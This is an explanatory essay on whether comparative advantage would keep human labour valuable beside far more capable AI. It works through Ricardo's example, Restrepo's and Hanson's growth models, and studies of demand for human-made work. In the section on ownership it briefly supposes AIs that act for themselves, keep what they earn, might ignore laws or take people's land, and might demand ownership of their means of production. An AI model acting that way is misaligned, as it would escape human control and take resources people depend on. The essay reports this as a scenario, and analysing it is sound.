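# Comparative advantage and whether trade would keep humans useful to far more capable AI

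## What comparative advantage proves, and what is claimed for humans and AI

Comparative advantage is the economic principle that explains why two people, firms or countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. The English economist David Ricardo gave the standard example in 1817, and for most of the time since, economists have used the principle to argue about tariffs and trade between countries.

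AI systems may come to do every kind of work better and faster than people. Several economists and AI policy researchers use comparative advantage to argue that this need not end human employment, since countries that are worse at producing everything still find things to export. Some people go further and conclude that a far more capable AI would have a selfish reason to cooperate with humans, because it would profit from dealing with them. Both conclusions rest on the same arithmetic.

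### Ricardo's cloth and wine

In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo supposed that a given amount of cloth takes a year's work from 100 men in England or 90 in Portugal, and a given amount of wine takes 120 in England or 80 in Portugal. Modern retellings usually count hours instead of men, which doesn't change the arithmetic.

| | Hours for one cloth | Hours for one wine | One of each, without trade | With specialization |
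|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 | 220 | 200 (two cloth) |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 | 170 | 160 (two wine) |
| Together | | | 390 | 360 |

Portuguese workers need fewer hours to make either good. Economists call this an absolute advantage, which means being able to produce more of a good than someone else with the same time or resources. If absolute advantage determined who makes what, nobody in Portugal would buy English cloth.

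But hours spent on cloth can't be spent on wine. The opportunity cost of using time or resources in one way is the most valuable alternative given up. (The term came after Ricardo; Gottfried Haberler restated the theory this way in 1930.) A unit of English cloth uses 100 hours that could have made 100/120, or five-sixths, of a unit of wine. A unit of Portuguese cloth uses 90 hours that could have made 90/80, or nine-eighths, of a unit of wine. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it can make that good at a lower opportunity cost than another producer can, so England has a comparative advantage in cloth. Portugal has one in wine, because making a unit of wine means giving up eight-ninths of a unit of cloth in Portugal and six-fifths in England.

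Without trade, the two countries spend 390 hours producing a total of two units of each good. If England makes all the cloth and Portugal all the wine, the same four units take 360 hours. The 30 hours saved are the gains from trade, meaning the extra that the parties have together because they specialize and exchange.

Trade can save hours overall and still leave one country worse off, depending on the rate at which the goods exchange. If one unit of cloth exchanges for one unit of wine, the English get their wine for 100 hours of work making cloth instead of 120 making wine, and the Portuguese get their cloth for 80 hours of work making wine instead of 90 making cloth. England saves 20 hours and Portugal saves 10. At 1.1 wine per cloth, the English spend about 91 hours for a unit of wine, while the Portuguese spend 88 for a unit of cloth and save only two. At 0.85 wine per cloth, the Portuguese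 spend 68 hours and the English about 118, so nearly all the benefit goes to Portugal. Any rate between five-sixths and nine-eighths of a unit of wine per unit of cloth leaves both sides better off than without trade. Demand and bargaining determine the rate within that range, and the theorem doesn't guarantee either side any minimum share of the gains above zero.

For the general proof, suppose a party needs *c* hours to make one unit of cloth and *w* hours to make one unit of wine, and one unit of cloth trades for *p* units of wine. Getting a unit of wine by trading cloth takes *c*/*p* hours, which is less than *w* whenever *p* is above *c*/*w*. Getting a unit of cloth by trading wine takes *w* × *p* hours, which is less than *c* whenever *p* is below *c*/*w*. So if two parties have different ratios *c*/*w*, both gain from trading at any price between those ratios.

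The result depends only on the ratios, which is why people apply it to AI. If every English worker were a thousand times slower, cloth would take 100,000 hours and wine 120,000, but the English ratio would still be five-sixths and both countries could still gain from trade. An hour of English work would buy much less, however. At a price of one for one, it used to buy what a Portuguese worker makes in 48 minutes, and now it would buy what that worker makes in about three seconds.

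The one exception in the algebra is when the two ratios are equal, because neither side then has a comparative advantage. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Will we ever run out of new jobs* gives the example of an AI that takes one microsecond to check a document's spelling and two to choose the colours for a graph, and a human who takes one minute and two minutes for the same tasks. The human would still add something to the total output, but it would not matter who did which job. An exact match across every task is unlikely, so the commenter expects trade to be profitable.

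Comparative advantage applies to individuals as well as countries. In a footnote, Ricardo described two men who can both make shoes and hats. One is better at both, by a fifth in hats and by a third in shoes, yet both gain if he makes only shoes and the other makes hats. Replacing the better craftsman with an AI gives nearly all of the modern argument.

### What the proof takes for granted

The example of England and Portugal assumes that both countries survive with or without trade, whatever the price of wine, and that nobody starves. An English worker whose hour of work buys three seconds of Portuguese work has gained by the theorem's standard, which compares his position with what he would have had without trade. He may still not earn enough to live on.

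Each country also owns itself, its land and its output, and can refuse a bad offer. England's outside option, meaning what it gets without trade, is to make both goods at home in 220 hours. "Both gain" means that each party does better than its outside option. That is little assurance for a party that has no land to fall back on, or for one that, like a horse in harness, cannot refuse and so is not trading in Ricardo's sense.

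Each side must be able to make something the other wants, and transaction costs must be low. Transaction costs are the time and money spent finding, instructing, waiting for, checking and paying a trading partner. If shipping and haggling took 35 hours in the example, they would outweigh the 30 hours saved, and both countries would do better not to trade.

Finally, the argument assumes that neither side can simply add workers, as Ricardo acknowledged. He wrote that if English capital and labour could move freely to Portugal, English capitalists and consumers in both countries would benefit from making both the cloth and the wine there, just as capital moves from London to Yorkshire when profits are higher there. He thought most owners of capital kept it at home because they feared for its safety abroad and disliked leaving their own country and its laws, and he said he would be sorry to see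 those feelings weaken. English weavers keep their customers in his example partly because Portugal has a limited number of workers. AI runs on computing capacity (compute), and investors can build more of it wherever it earns the most.

### Who applies the result to AI

The claims range from confident predictions to cautious statements of what is possible. David Deming, an economist and dean of Harvard College, makes one of the confident ones, and devoted a 2026 episode of his podcast to the subject. He maintains that human work will not end with artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do the whole range of human mental work) or with superintelligence, which would far exceed it. In support, he cites the economist Paul Samuelson, who offered comparative advantage when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam challenged him to name a result in the social sciences that was both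 true and not trivial. Deming says he disagrees with a friendly adversary, Tom Cunningham of the AI evaluation organisation METR, about whether the principle survives AI that anyone can copy endlessly for free. Deming's claim that human work will continue is compatible with people working full days for very little pay.

In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) wrote that the law of comparative advantage "strongly suggests" most workers will still have useful tasks after robots and automation have advanced considerably. They called it "nonsensical" to predict that machines will have both an absolute and a comparative advantage over humans in everything. Machines can't have a comparative advantage in everything, because a lower opportunity cost in one good implies a higher one in another. But they could have an absolute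 advantage in everything, as Portugal does in Ricardo's example. Mokyr and colleagues did not promise that the useful tasks would pay well. They thought some classes of workers might need their wages topped up through redistribution, and that governments might have to provide food, housing, education and health care.

The economist Noah Smith made the best-known version of the argument in 2024 and reposted it with clarifications two years later (Smith 2026, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*). He accepts that AI may become better than people at every task. He gives the example of a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because his time is limited and he can't work on deals while he types. Smith argues that compute limits AI in the same way. The supply at any moment is finite, and human brains don't need it, so he thinks it may make sense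 to leave even a doctor's appointment to a human doctor while the AI does something more valuable.

Readers took Smith to be guaranteeing good jobs for everyone. In the repost, he says he called them only possible, on the condition that something limits the total amount of AI without limiting humans in the same way. The original essay went slightly further, calling them "perhaps even likely". Energy does not meet the condition, because people need it too. Smith concedes that if making more compute took only more energy, AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until ordinary people could not afford food. He now reads his essay as a case for some legal limit on the land and energy that data centers use.

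A 2026 essay on Econlib, an economics website, uses the example of a weaver's household in nineteenth-century Lancashire. The master does everything twice as fast as the apprentice, but leaves the apprentice to wind bobbins because every hour he spends winding is an hour away from the loom. Taken literally, being exactly twice as fast at everything would leave neither of them with a comparative advantage. The example works because the master's lead is larger at the loom, where only he can keep the pace the merchant demands, and above all because the household has only one master, who needs help because, like Smith's venture capitalist, he can't be copied.

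The essay applies this to radiologists. Algorithms now read chest X-rays better than they do, but a radiologist still talks to the patient, coordinates with other clinicians and judges whether an abnormality calls for treatment. The essay combines two arguments here. The first is Ricardo's, that the compute could be reading thousands of other scans. The second is that the algorithm does not produce a treatment decision, a gap in AI's abilities that closes if AI improves. David Oks, quoted in *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, also fails to separate the two when he asks whether adding a human can improve the output in any way. The post replies that humans with AI do often beat AI alone today, especially on problems with unclear goals or a lot of context, but that calling this comparative advantage leaves out what determines whether it continues.

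The Econlib essay grants that comparative advantage does not determine how the parties divide the gains, and it cites a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages settle at the cost of the compute that would replace the worker. It offers the reassurance that compute may stop getting cheaper. The cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, but the essay calculates that shrinking today's transistors to the width of one carbon atom would yield only another 140-fold reduction. This reassurance is weak because transistors did not shrink anything like 280-fold in those two years. Most of the saving must have come from elsewhere, so a limit on transistor size does not limit how cheap AI work can become.

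In 2025, Seb Krier built a small interactive website to illustrate the theorem. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, introduce him as the policy lead for AGI at Google DeepMind. On the site, ten humans and ten AIs divide up the work of an economy. Even when the AIs are far better at every task, total output is highest if the humans work too. In the site's best plan, the humans make furniture and other crafts and give therapy, while the AIs do research.

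Some critics read the site as a promise that humans would be fine alongside superintelligence. They objected that nobody would stop at ten AIs when more hardware means more of them, and that crafts and therapy are things other humans want but an AI does not. Krier denied promising this. In a reply beneath his own announcement, he wrote that comparative advantage is not enough to secure human flourishing, which also has to depend on other mechanisms, and he told one critic that it would not by itself make the development of AI go well. With that caveat, the demonstration is sound as an account of which worker should do which task to maximize total output, but an efficient allocation of tasks is compatible with almost any wage. The objection about numbers still stands, because the site fixes the number of AIs at ten, just as Ricardo assumed that the Portuguese could not move.

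*Five Misunderstandings About AI's Labor Impacts*, an essay Seyed Hosseini co-wrote, makes the most guarded claim. It says comparative advantage "could" support full employment, provided that the benefit of hiring humans exceeds the cost of fitting them into the work. It adds that full employment at extremely low wages is not an outcome most people would want.

### Four claims in one

Getting from Ricardo to the comfortable conclusion, in which humans remain useful and decently paid partners of a far more capable AI, takes four claims:

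1. Gains exist: humans and AIs produce more by dividing the work between them than by working apart.
2. The human share of those gains covers living costs. It must at least reach subsistence cost, the cost of the food, shelter and energy that keep one human alive.
3. Trading beats taking. Whoever controls the AI does better by paying humans than by seizing what they own.
4. All this lasts while AI grows more capable, cheaper and more numerous.

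Ricardo's arithmetic supports only the claim that gains from trade exist, and only where his assumptions hold. The other claims about humans and AI need separate evidence, and any one of them can be false even if the others are true. Trade may be profitable at a wage too low to live on. An AI may find human work worth paying for but value the land under the workers' houses more. Wages may rise for a decade and then collapse.

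Much of the public disagreement arises because people defend one of these claims against an attack on another. Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI will not make labor worthless*, argued that people would keep finding profitable ways to work alongside automated production, as they have in the past. A reader objected that comparative advantage guaranteed him work but not enough to eat. According to other readers, Tabarrok granted the point. Doing so did not contradict his argument that gains from trade exist, because the reader was asking about the human share of those gains.

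### Who owns the AI

Tabarrok also argued that humans control the wealth AI creates and will spend it on human ends. This is a claim about ownership, not comparative advantage, and it changes what the four claims mean.

Suppose first that humans own the AIs. An AI is then a piece of capital, like a loom, and whatever it earns goes to some person. In Ricardo's example, the AI's owners take the place of Portugal. Wages could fall below the cost of subsistence without anyone going hungry if people held shares in the AI companies, or if governments taxed the owners and paid everyone else an income. The results would be dreadful if a few people owned everything and shared nothing. In this case, whether the strong respect the property of the weak depends on people, courts and elections.

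If the AIs act for themselves, keeping what they earn, pursuing their own aims and deciding whom to deal with, the profits of AI no longer reach any human automatically. People live on what the AIs pay them and on whatever land and other property they still hold. They keep that property only as long as the AIs respect their ownership or someone can force them to. Taxing the owners would help only if a government could tax the AIs. Smith says that his essay assumes human ownership, and one of his worries is that AI might one day demand to own its means of production. Deming's podcast, the Econlib essay and Mokyr and colleagues are also about jobs in a market with working laws. They offer little evidence about an AI that could choose to ignore those laws.

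The wage itself depends less on who owns the AI. In a market where everyone follows the rules, an employer decides what to pay for an hour of human work by comparing it with the next best way to do the job, and the result is much the same whether the employer is a person or an AI.

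## Working out what an hour of human work is worth

When an AI can do a job, an employer can use compute instead of hiring a person, but that compute has an opportunity cost. Smith gives an example in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. In a one-hour appointment, an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value and a human doctor produces $200. The compute that runs the AI doctor could instead run an AI electrical engineer and produce $2,000. The human therefore gets the job, even though the AI is five times as productive at it. A human doctor and an AI engineer together produce $2,200, compared with $1,000 if the compute goes to the appointment.

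The job can pay at most $200, since no patient would pay more than the appointment is worth. Predicting how the $200 would change as AI improves is harder, because Smith takes the three dollar figures as given and better AI would change all of them. The calculation is easier to follow in goods than in dollars.

### Reports and inspections

Suppose an economy needs reports and site inspections. One AI-hour, meaning the compute that runs one AI worker for one hour, produces 100 reports or 20 inspections. A human produces one report or two inspections in an hour, so the AI has an absolute advantage in both.

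The AI gives up five reports for each inspection it does, because it could produce 100 reports in the time it takes to do 20 inspections. The human gives up half a report per inspection, so the human has the comparative advantage in inspections and should do them.

Her hour is worth the compute it saves. The AI would need 2/20, or 0.1, AI-hours to do her two inspections. That is the replication cost of her hour, the number of AI-hours needed to do what a human does in one hour. The AI can write 10 more reports in the 0.1 AI-hours she frees, so her hour is worth 10 reports, though she could write only one herself.

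She would be better off with any wage above one report, and an employer would profit from any wage below 10. If the going wage were eight reports, the owner of an AI could hire her, move a tenth of an AI-hour from inspecting to writing, and keep two reports. Other owners would compete for the same profit and bid the wage up to 10. Those 10 reports are her marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of an input, which sets the input's pay in a competitive market. She then receives all nine reports of the gains from trade. If a single company owned all the AI, it could offer her only two reports, and she would still do better than on her own.

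Now let the AI improve.

| | AI's output in an hour | Replication cost of the human's hour | Value of the human's hour | Gains from trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 reports or 20 inspections | 0.1 AI-hours | 10 reports | 9 reports |
| Ten times better at inspections only | 100 reports or 200 inspections | 0.01 AI-hours | 1 report | None |
| Ten times better at both | 1,000 reports or 200 inspections | 0.01 AI-hours | 10 reports | 9 reports |

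Both improvements cut the replication cost to 0.01 AI-hours. If the AI improves only at inspections, an AI-hour is still worth 100 reports, so the human's hour is worth one report, which she could have written herself. She and the AI now each give up half a report to do an inspection, so trade adds nothing. This is the exception in Ricardo's algebra. Her hourly wage can't fall below one report, though. If the AI reached 400 inspections an hour, she would switch to writing, and her one report would buy four inspections.

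If the AI becomes ten times as productive at both reports and inspections, an AI-hour is worth 1,000 reports, and a hundredth of an AI-hour is worth 10. Her wage, measured in reports, stays the same because each inspection still takes the AI as long as five reports. Her pay is at risk when the AI improves mainly at inspections, the work she sells.

Her wage is still 10 reports, but it now buys only 36 seconds of the AI's time, down from six minutes. This does her no harm while she spends her pay on reports or anything else that AI makes more cheaply. It hurts when she has to outbid the AI's owners for something they both need, such as land or energy, because an owner can now offer ten times as many reports for the site of her house. Her share of total output also shrinks. An hour of AI work and an hour of human work used to yield the equivalent of 110 reports, of which she earned 10, and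 they now yield 1,010. The AI used to give up less than two reports for each minute it spent instructing her. It now gives up almost 17, which is more than the 10 that her hour of work adds.

### Restrepo's model of a whole economy

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, carried the same calculation over to an entire economy. He is an economist at Yale and has sat on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic since May 2025. For each kind of work, he writes

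*X* = *L* + *q*/*α*

where *X* is the amount of that work the economy gets done, *L* is the human labour that goes into it, *q* is the compute that goes into it, and *α* is the replication cost. In the example, *α* is 0.1 for inspections and 0.01 for reports. Total output is *Y* = *F*(*X*₁, *X*₂, …), where *F* combines all the kinds of work. Restrepo assumes that more of any kind raises output, that piling up one kind alone brings diminishing returns, and that doubling every kind doubles output, a property called constant returns to scale. The economy has a total amount of compute, *Q*, to divide among the tasks, and each person has a skill that fits some of the tasks and not others.

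He then makes two assumptions about technology. The first is that AGI arrives, which he defines as *α* reaching a finite value for every kind of work, so that enough compute can do anything a person does, even if the price is extremely high. This includes physical work, because he counts robots and the energy they use as part of compute. The second is that compute keeps growing without limit.

What happens next depends on whether the work is a bottleneck or supplementary. Work is a bottleneck if output can grow forever only when either the amount of that work or its value also grows without limit. Restrepo suggests producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, maintaining infrastructure, and science as examples. Work is supplementary if output can keep growing while both its amount and its value stay bounded. His possible examples include arts and crafts, hospitality, design, customer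 support and academic economics.

In the long run AI does at least part of every bottleneck. Suppose humans alone did one of them. The supply of humans is fixed while everything else grows, so one more hour of that work would become more and more valuable. Once the replication costs have settled, adding compute never raises the value of one more unit of compute. The hour would therefore eventually be worth more than the *α* units of compute that would replace it, and moving compute into the task would raise output.

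This is consistent with Ricardo's theory, even though his England and Portugal each made one good. Restrepo points out that the theory predicts only that at least one partner specializes. A partner that is large enough makes both goods. Suppose 1,000 of the original AIs work beside ten humans, and every ten reports need one inspection. The humans can do 20 inspections an hour. If the AIs only wrote, they would produce 100,000 reports an hour and the economy would be 9,980 inspections short. So about a third of the AIs have to inspect, while the humans do nothing else. Because AIs do both jobs, their trade-off of five reports per inspection sets the price for everyone, much as the world price of wheat sets the price in a small country.

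The 1,000 AIs alone produce 66,667 inspected reports an hour. Adding the ten humans raises the total to 66,733, the same increase as adding one more AI. This is what Restrepo means when he says that output becomes additive. Before the AIs could inspect, output was multiplicative. The humans' 20 inspections limited the economy to 200 inspected reports no matter how many AIs it had, and doubling the number of humans would have doubled output.

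The general proof measures people in units of compute. An hour of labour on a task does the same as *α* units of compute, so call *q* + *αL* the effective compute on that task. The work done is (*q* + *αL*)/*α*, which depends on the total and not on who supplied it. The economy is therefore dividing a single pool, made up of *Q* plus everyone's *αL*, and with constant returns a pool twice as large yields twice the output:

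*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + the sum of *αL* over all tasks)

Here *A* is the output that one more unit of compute produces. The step works only if AI already does some of the work in every task, since otherwise the economy could not shift the pool freely between tasks.

People add most to the pool by doing whichever of their tasks has the highest *α*. Restrepo calls that highest value the compute-equivalent units (CEU) of their skill, and the wage follows:

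*W* = *A* × CEU

In the example, an AI-hour is worth 100 reports, and an AI needs 0.1 hours to do what the human does in an hour at their best task, so the human's wage is 10 reports an hour.

Some supplementary work may stay entirely in human hands, but in the model it pays less than *A* × CEU. If it paid more, someone would automate it. So many people already do this work that its price is too low to justify using compute on it.

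The labour share, meaning the fraction of all income that goes to workers, can be no larger than people's share of the pool. Population limits that part of the pool while *Q* grows, so the share goes to zero. Restrepo puts one human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ flops (calculations per second) and the world's computers, on a 2023 estimate, at 10²¹, equal to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. He cites a long-run possibility of 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains at the top estimate come to roughly 10²⁸, or one part in 10²⁶ of that. A press account by Lichtenberg (2026), *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, gives 10¹⁸ for all human brains combined. That is too low by a factor of eight billion and would mean that the world's computers already had a thousand times the computing power of all humanity. Brains are only a rough guide, because the model measures work by the compute needed to do it,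 and a pocket calculator can do an hour of a person's arithmetic with far less compute than a brain has.

### Whether wages fall

Wages can be high even when labour's share of income is near zero, if the economy is large enough. Restrepo goes further and argues that total wages with AGI cannot be lower than in an economy that never had AI. If a small group of workers withdrew to a zone without AI and worked as before, they would produce what they used to. But a competitive economy already allocates workers to maximise output, so moving the group cannot raise the total. The workers must therefore have been contributing at least as much where they were.

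The argument is about total wages, so particular groups can still lose. It also depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce inputs. Restrepo concedes that a zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for anything else in short supply, though he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a formal response to the chapter, object that the argument compares full automation with no automation, while today's workers are somewhere in between. The inspection example shows why this matters. Without AI, a human needs ten and a half hours to write ten reports and do the one inspection they require, so an hour of work yields slightly less than one inspected report. Once AIs can write but not inspect, writing is abundant and inspectors are scarce, so an hour of human work is worth 20 inspected reports.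 When the AIs learn to inspect too, output rises more than three-hundredfold, but the value of a human's hour drops to 6.7 reports. The worker then earns seven times what she would have without AI, but two-thirds less than she did before AIs could inspect.

Restrepo's account of the transition includes such drops. If progress in AI's abilities determines how fast automation proceeds, the wage for a skill drops suddenly when AI learns the last task that only workers with that skill could do. If the supply of compute does, wages move smoothly, because nobody automates a task until the compute costs no more than the worker. Thompson and colleagues expect a mix of the two patterns across occupations. They also cite evidence that wages have tended to fall when automation took over the most expert part of a job. They warn that if AI's owners gained overwhelming political power, pay might stop following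 marginal product at all.

They also dispute the assumption that compute keeps growing, because somebody has to pay for it and for many tasks AI costs far more than a person does. They cite a 2024 analysis of work that computer vision could already do, which estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. This objection is about when the model's end state would arrive, not what wages would be once it did.

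In the equation *X* = *L* + *q*/*α*, an hour of human work always adds something. Benzell and Fradkin question this in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about the chapter. Fradkin asks what a person would do in a fully automated chip factory, and suspects that their contribution would be negative. Restrepo's workers need no equipment, but real workers do, and Benzell worries that investors may stop building it once robots offer a better return. Benzell still gives a 70 per cent chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today, and more than 90 per cent that the labour share will have fallen a great deal.

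### Jobs that don't divide neatly

The calculation so far prices each task separately. But the steps in a real job depend on one another, which can raise or lower the wage.

If a person still has to check what the AI produces, the employer pays for both compute and checking. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) includes both in its rule for automation, under which firms hand a task to AI only when compute plus human review costs no more than human work. Suppose that replacing an hour of inspecting takes 0.1 AI-hours, worth 10 reports, plus 12 minutes of human review. At an hourly wage of 12.5 reports, the review costs 2.5 reports, which brings the total to 12.5 and the employer breaks even. The need for review therefore raises the break-even wage from 10 reports to 12.5, or by 25 per cent, for as long as the AI's work needs checking.

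Checking can also reduce what a human's work is worth. When an AI does several steps in a row, someone need only check the final result, whereas a human in the middle of the sequence has to receive work from the AI and hand work back. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) proves that, however large the human's advantage at a step, the cheapest arrangement gives that step to AI under some conditions in the neighbouring steps. An AI that photographs a site and writes the report may also do the inspection in between, even though the human has the comparative advantage in inspection.

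*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is about the value of working together. In its illustrative economy, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores, which gives more weight to low scores. A firm of coders alone has a competence of 1.8, while an equal mix of coders and writers averages 5 on both skills and has a competence of 5. Before any AI enters, adding the writers raises a coder's pay from 1.49 to 4.13, in units where running one AI costs 1, even though the coder's skills haven't changed. Coordinators score 1 at both tasks but earn 2.41, because they let a larger team work without its members getting in each other's way.

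Judged only by a test of isolated tasks, those coordinators would seem worth almost nothing, so a low score on such a test does not imply a low replication cost. But in the same model, a worker whose abilities exactly match the AI's is worth the cost of running one AI. And if AIs learn to coordinate well enough that each addition to a team makes the rest more productive, large AI firms can abruptly drive out human firms. Imas and colleagues present these as scenarios, not forecasts.

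### Work that people want a human to do

A robot might play the violin as well as any soloist and still disappoint an audience that came to hear a person. This is the most popular answer to what people will do for a living, and in Restrepo's terms it means that some work has a very high *α*. He thinks *α* is high for such work but finite. He asks whether you would still insist on a human therapist if you could have an AI that knew you perfectly, never tired and used vast amounts of compute to help you. Such a system might be too expensive to be practical, but then the therapist would keep the job because of the price of compute.

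For some work, even that seems to overstate what machines can do. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, because human struggle makes sport worth watching. Benzell's example is the *pidyon haben*, a Jewish ceremony in which parents of a firstborn son pay five silver coins to a kohen, a member of the priestly family. Fradkin could easily imagine a virtual kohen, but Benzell replied that a human rabbi would decide whether it counted.

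When *α* is this high, the cost of replacing the worker no longer limits the wage. Pay depends on how much people want the service and how many others offer it. If half the population became violinists, for example, violinists would earn very little. So the argument holds only if buyers want a lot of human work and keep wanting it as everything else gets cheaper.

In theory even a mild taste for human work could be enough. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, uses this measure of a consumer's satisfaction:

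*u* = 10(1 − *e*^(−*K*)) + (1 − *e*^(−*L*))

*K* is the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* the quantity of human work. Machines can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and people at most one, and nobody needs human work to live well. But each additional machine-made good is worth much less than the one before. If *L* stays at 1 and prices are proportional to the value of the next unit of each, labour receives 9 per cent of spending when *K* is 1, 52 per cent when it is 5 and 99 per cent when it is 10. Restrepo's model excludes this result because it gives every kind of work a finite replication cost, and because under constant returns the economy's demand for what machines make is never satisfied.

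Trammell does not expect it to happen. People may tire of cars and clothes, but other things that don't depend on human labour stay scarce, such as natural beaches, or stay worth buying more of, such as extra years of life. In lawsuits and wars, each side needs more than the other has. Human company also takes time that could be spent on something else, so if machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, people might not go to a concert even if the ticket were free. He still thinks wages could rise in absolute terms while labour's share goes to zero.

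The economist Alex Imas, a co-author of the DeepMind model, is more hopeful. In *What will be scarce?*, he predicts that as AI makes ordinary goods cheap, spending and jobs will move to what he calls the relational sector, where the person providing a service is part of what the customer buys. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality as well as the arts. The richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio is much larger for things like restaurant meals, entertainment and education. He also cites Starbucks, which automated its cafés, decided this was a mistake and began adding baristas.

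The size of the sector depends on what is counted in it. Forethought puts wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation at under 0.6 per cent of GDP. Imas counts nearly 50 million workers in his broader category. That count is a poor measure of demand for humans as such, since most nurses and teachers have their jobs today because no machine can do them. In a comment beneath the essay, Trammell adds that although the rich have always spent more on human performers, and we are hundreds of times richer than people were in the Dark Ages, performers still get almost none of our spending, presumably because inventors kept coming up with other things to buy.

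Experiments can separate the value people place on human involvement from the value of the service itself. Many show people the same work labelled as made by a human or by a machine. According to the review *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people like a painting less, and rate it as less beautiful and less valuable, when they believe a machine made it. Music and news headlines show similar effects. In a survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, though they did not have to pay anything when they answered.

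In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 per cent and that of an AI-made print by 21 per cent. This suggests that human artists have an advantage in selling one-of-a-kind objects.

The best test of ordinary buying found no such advantage. In *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), participants designed simple computer games with the help of an AI coding agent, and an AI designed others by itself. Other participants then stated how much of their own bonus money they would give up to play each game, under rules that gave them an incentive to answer honestly. The three studies involved 1,025 people in total. In the first, participants offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human ones. Professionals from creative industries also did worse than the AI,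 even though it worked from a single prompt and could not test its games.

Some buyers saw labels saying who had designed each game. The AI's games fetched 6.8 cents more than the human ones without labels and 6.0 cents more with them, and the change in that premium was well within chance. Buyers had read the labels, since they later recalled them correctly for 93 per cent of games. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

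These were one-minute games for small sums, though, and every human designer had used an AI to write the code, so "human-made" meant less than it does for a handmade pot. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that their results may not extend to star musicians or authors, and that buyers who knew the maker might behave differently. The experiments suggest that people pay extra when they value human involvement in itself, as with a unique artwork, but little or nothing extra when they mainly want a good product. That leaves room for human work, but probably much less than Imas's 50 million jobs.

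All the buyers in these studies were people. If humans own the AI, the owners can afford a lot of human company, and buying it passes some of AI's profits on to workers, though a small group of owners would have time for only so much of it. If the AIs keep what they earn, a concert that one person sells to another moves money between them but doesn't give people any of what AI produces. To buy anything from the AIs, people would have to sell them something, and there is no evidence that an AI would pay extra for music because a human played it.

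## What changes when AI workers can be copied cheaply

Smith's venture capitalist hires a slower typist because there is only one of him. If he could buy a copy of himself to do the typing, he would compare the typist's wage with the price of the copy, and the value of his own time would no longer matter.

An AI worker is a program, so its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow. Robin Hanson, an economist who has modelled machine workers since the 1990s, guessed in his IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity* that the first machine with a human-level mind might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy only millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Companies would also save on education, because they could train a few machines intensely and copy the best. Each copy still needs chips, electricity and a building, so their cost limits the number of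 AI workers.

### Building until rents fall to cost

In the example of reports and inspections, an AI-hour produces 100 reports, and an hour of human inspecting saves a tenth of an AI-hour. Suppose chips are scarce and an AI-hour rents for $20. A report then costs 20 cents, and no employer will pay the human more than $2 an hour, because $2 rents enough compute to do her work.

Now suppose that supplying another AI-hour costs only $2, including electricity, a share of the chips and the building, and a normal return for investors. Anyone who adds capacity makes an extra $18 on every hour of it, so investors keep building until competition brings the rent down to about $2. A report then costs 2 cents, and the human's hour is worth at most 20 cents. In general, once builders have caught up,

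*W* ≤ *α* × *c*

where *W* is the hourly wage, *α* is the replication cost of the worker's hour, and *c* is what it costs to supply an AI-hour. This is Restrepo's wage formula with the cost of compute in place of its value. It applies only to work that AI can do and that customers will accept from it. The dollar figure can also mislead, since reports have become ten times cheaper along with her labour.

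### Hanson's growth model

Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, announced a first formal model of such an economy, and a longer paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, develops it. With his sample numbers, output is

*Y* = *T* × *L*^0.25 × *K*^0.5 × *M*^0.02

where *T* is the general level of technology, *M* is ordinary computers, and *K* is all other capital, including education. *L* is labour, which counts people and any machines intelligent enough to replace them.

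At first such machines cost far more than they could earn, so nobody builds any. *L* then consists only of people, and the wage is a quarter of output per person. In this phase computers complement human labour, because cheaper computers raise output and wages rise with it.

Eventually computers become cheap enough for a machine worker to repay its cost. Investors build machine workers until another one earns no more than an ordinary computer of the same price. Since a person and a machine worker do the same job, they earn the same, so the human wage falls with the price of computers. If that price halves every two years, the wage does too, as long as interest rates stay steady. Meanwhile, annual economic growth jumps from 4.3 to 45 per cent. The wage is the same whether people own the machines or the machines work for themselves and pay off the debt from their construction.

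Hanson found a similar pattern when machines take over jobs one by one. In the magazine article, he compares the process to a rising sea. People lose the jobs the water covers, but cheap machine work makes the remaining jobs more valuable. Wages can rise for a long time and then drop when the water reaches a wide plateau of jobs that are about equally hard for machines. The plateau need not be very flat. In one of his calculations, people's advantage over computers is three times as large in a job harder than three-quarters of all jobs as in one harder than only a quarter, yet machines go from doing 25 per cent of job types to 75 per cent in four years.

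Hanson describes two ways people could still prosper. If they keep spending a fixed share of income on services that only humans can provide, wages keep rising with the economy. People who own a steady share of the capital get richer whatever happens to wages.

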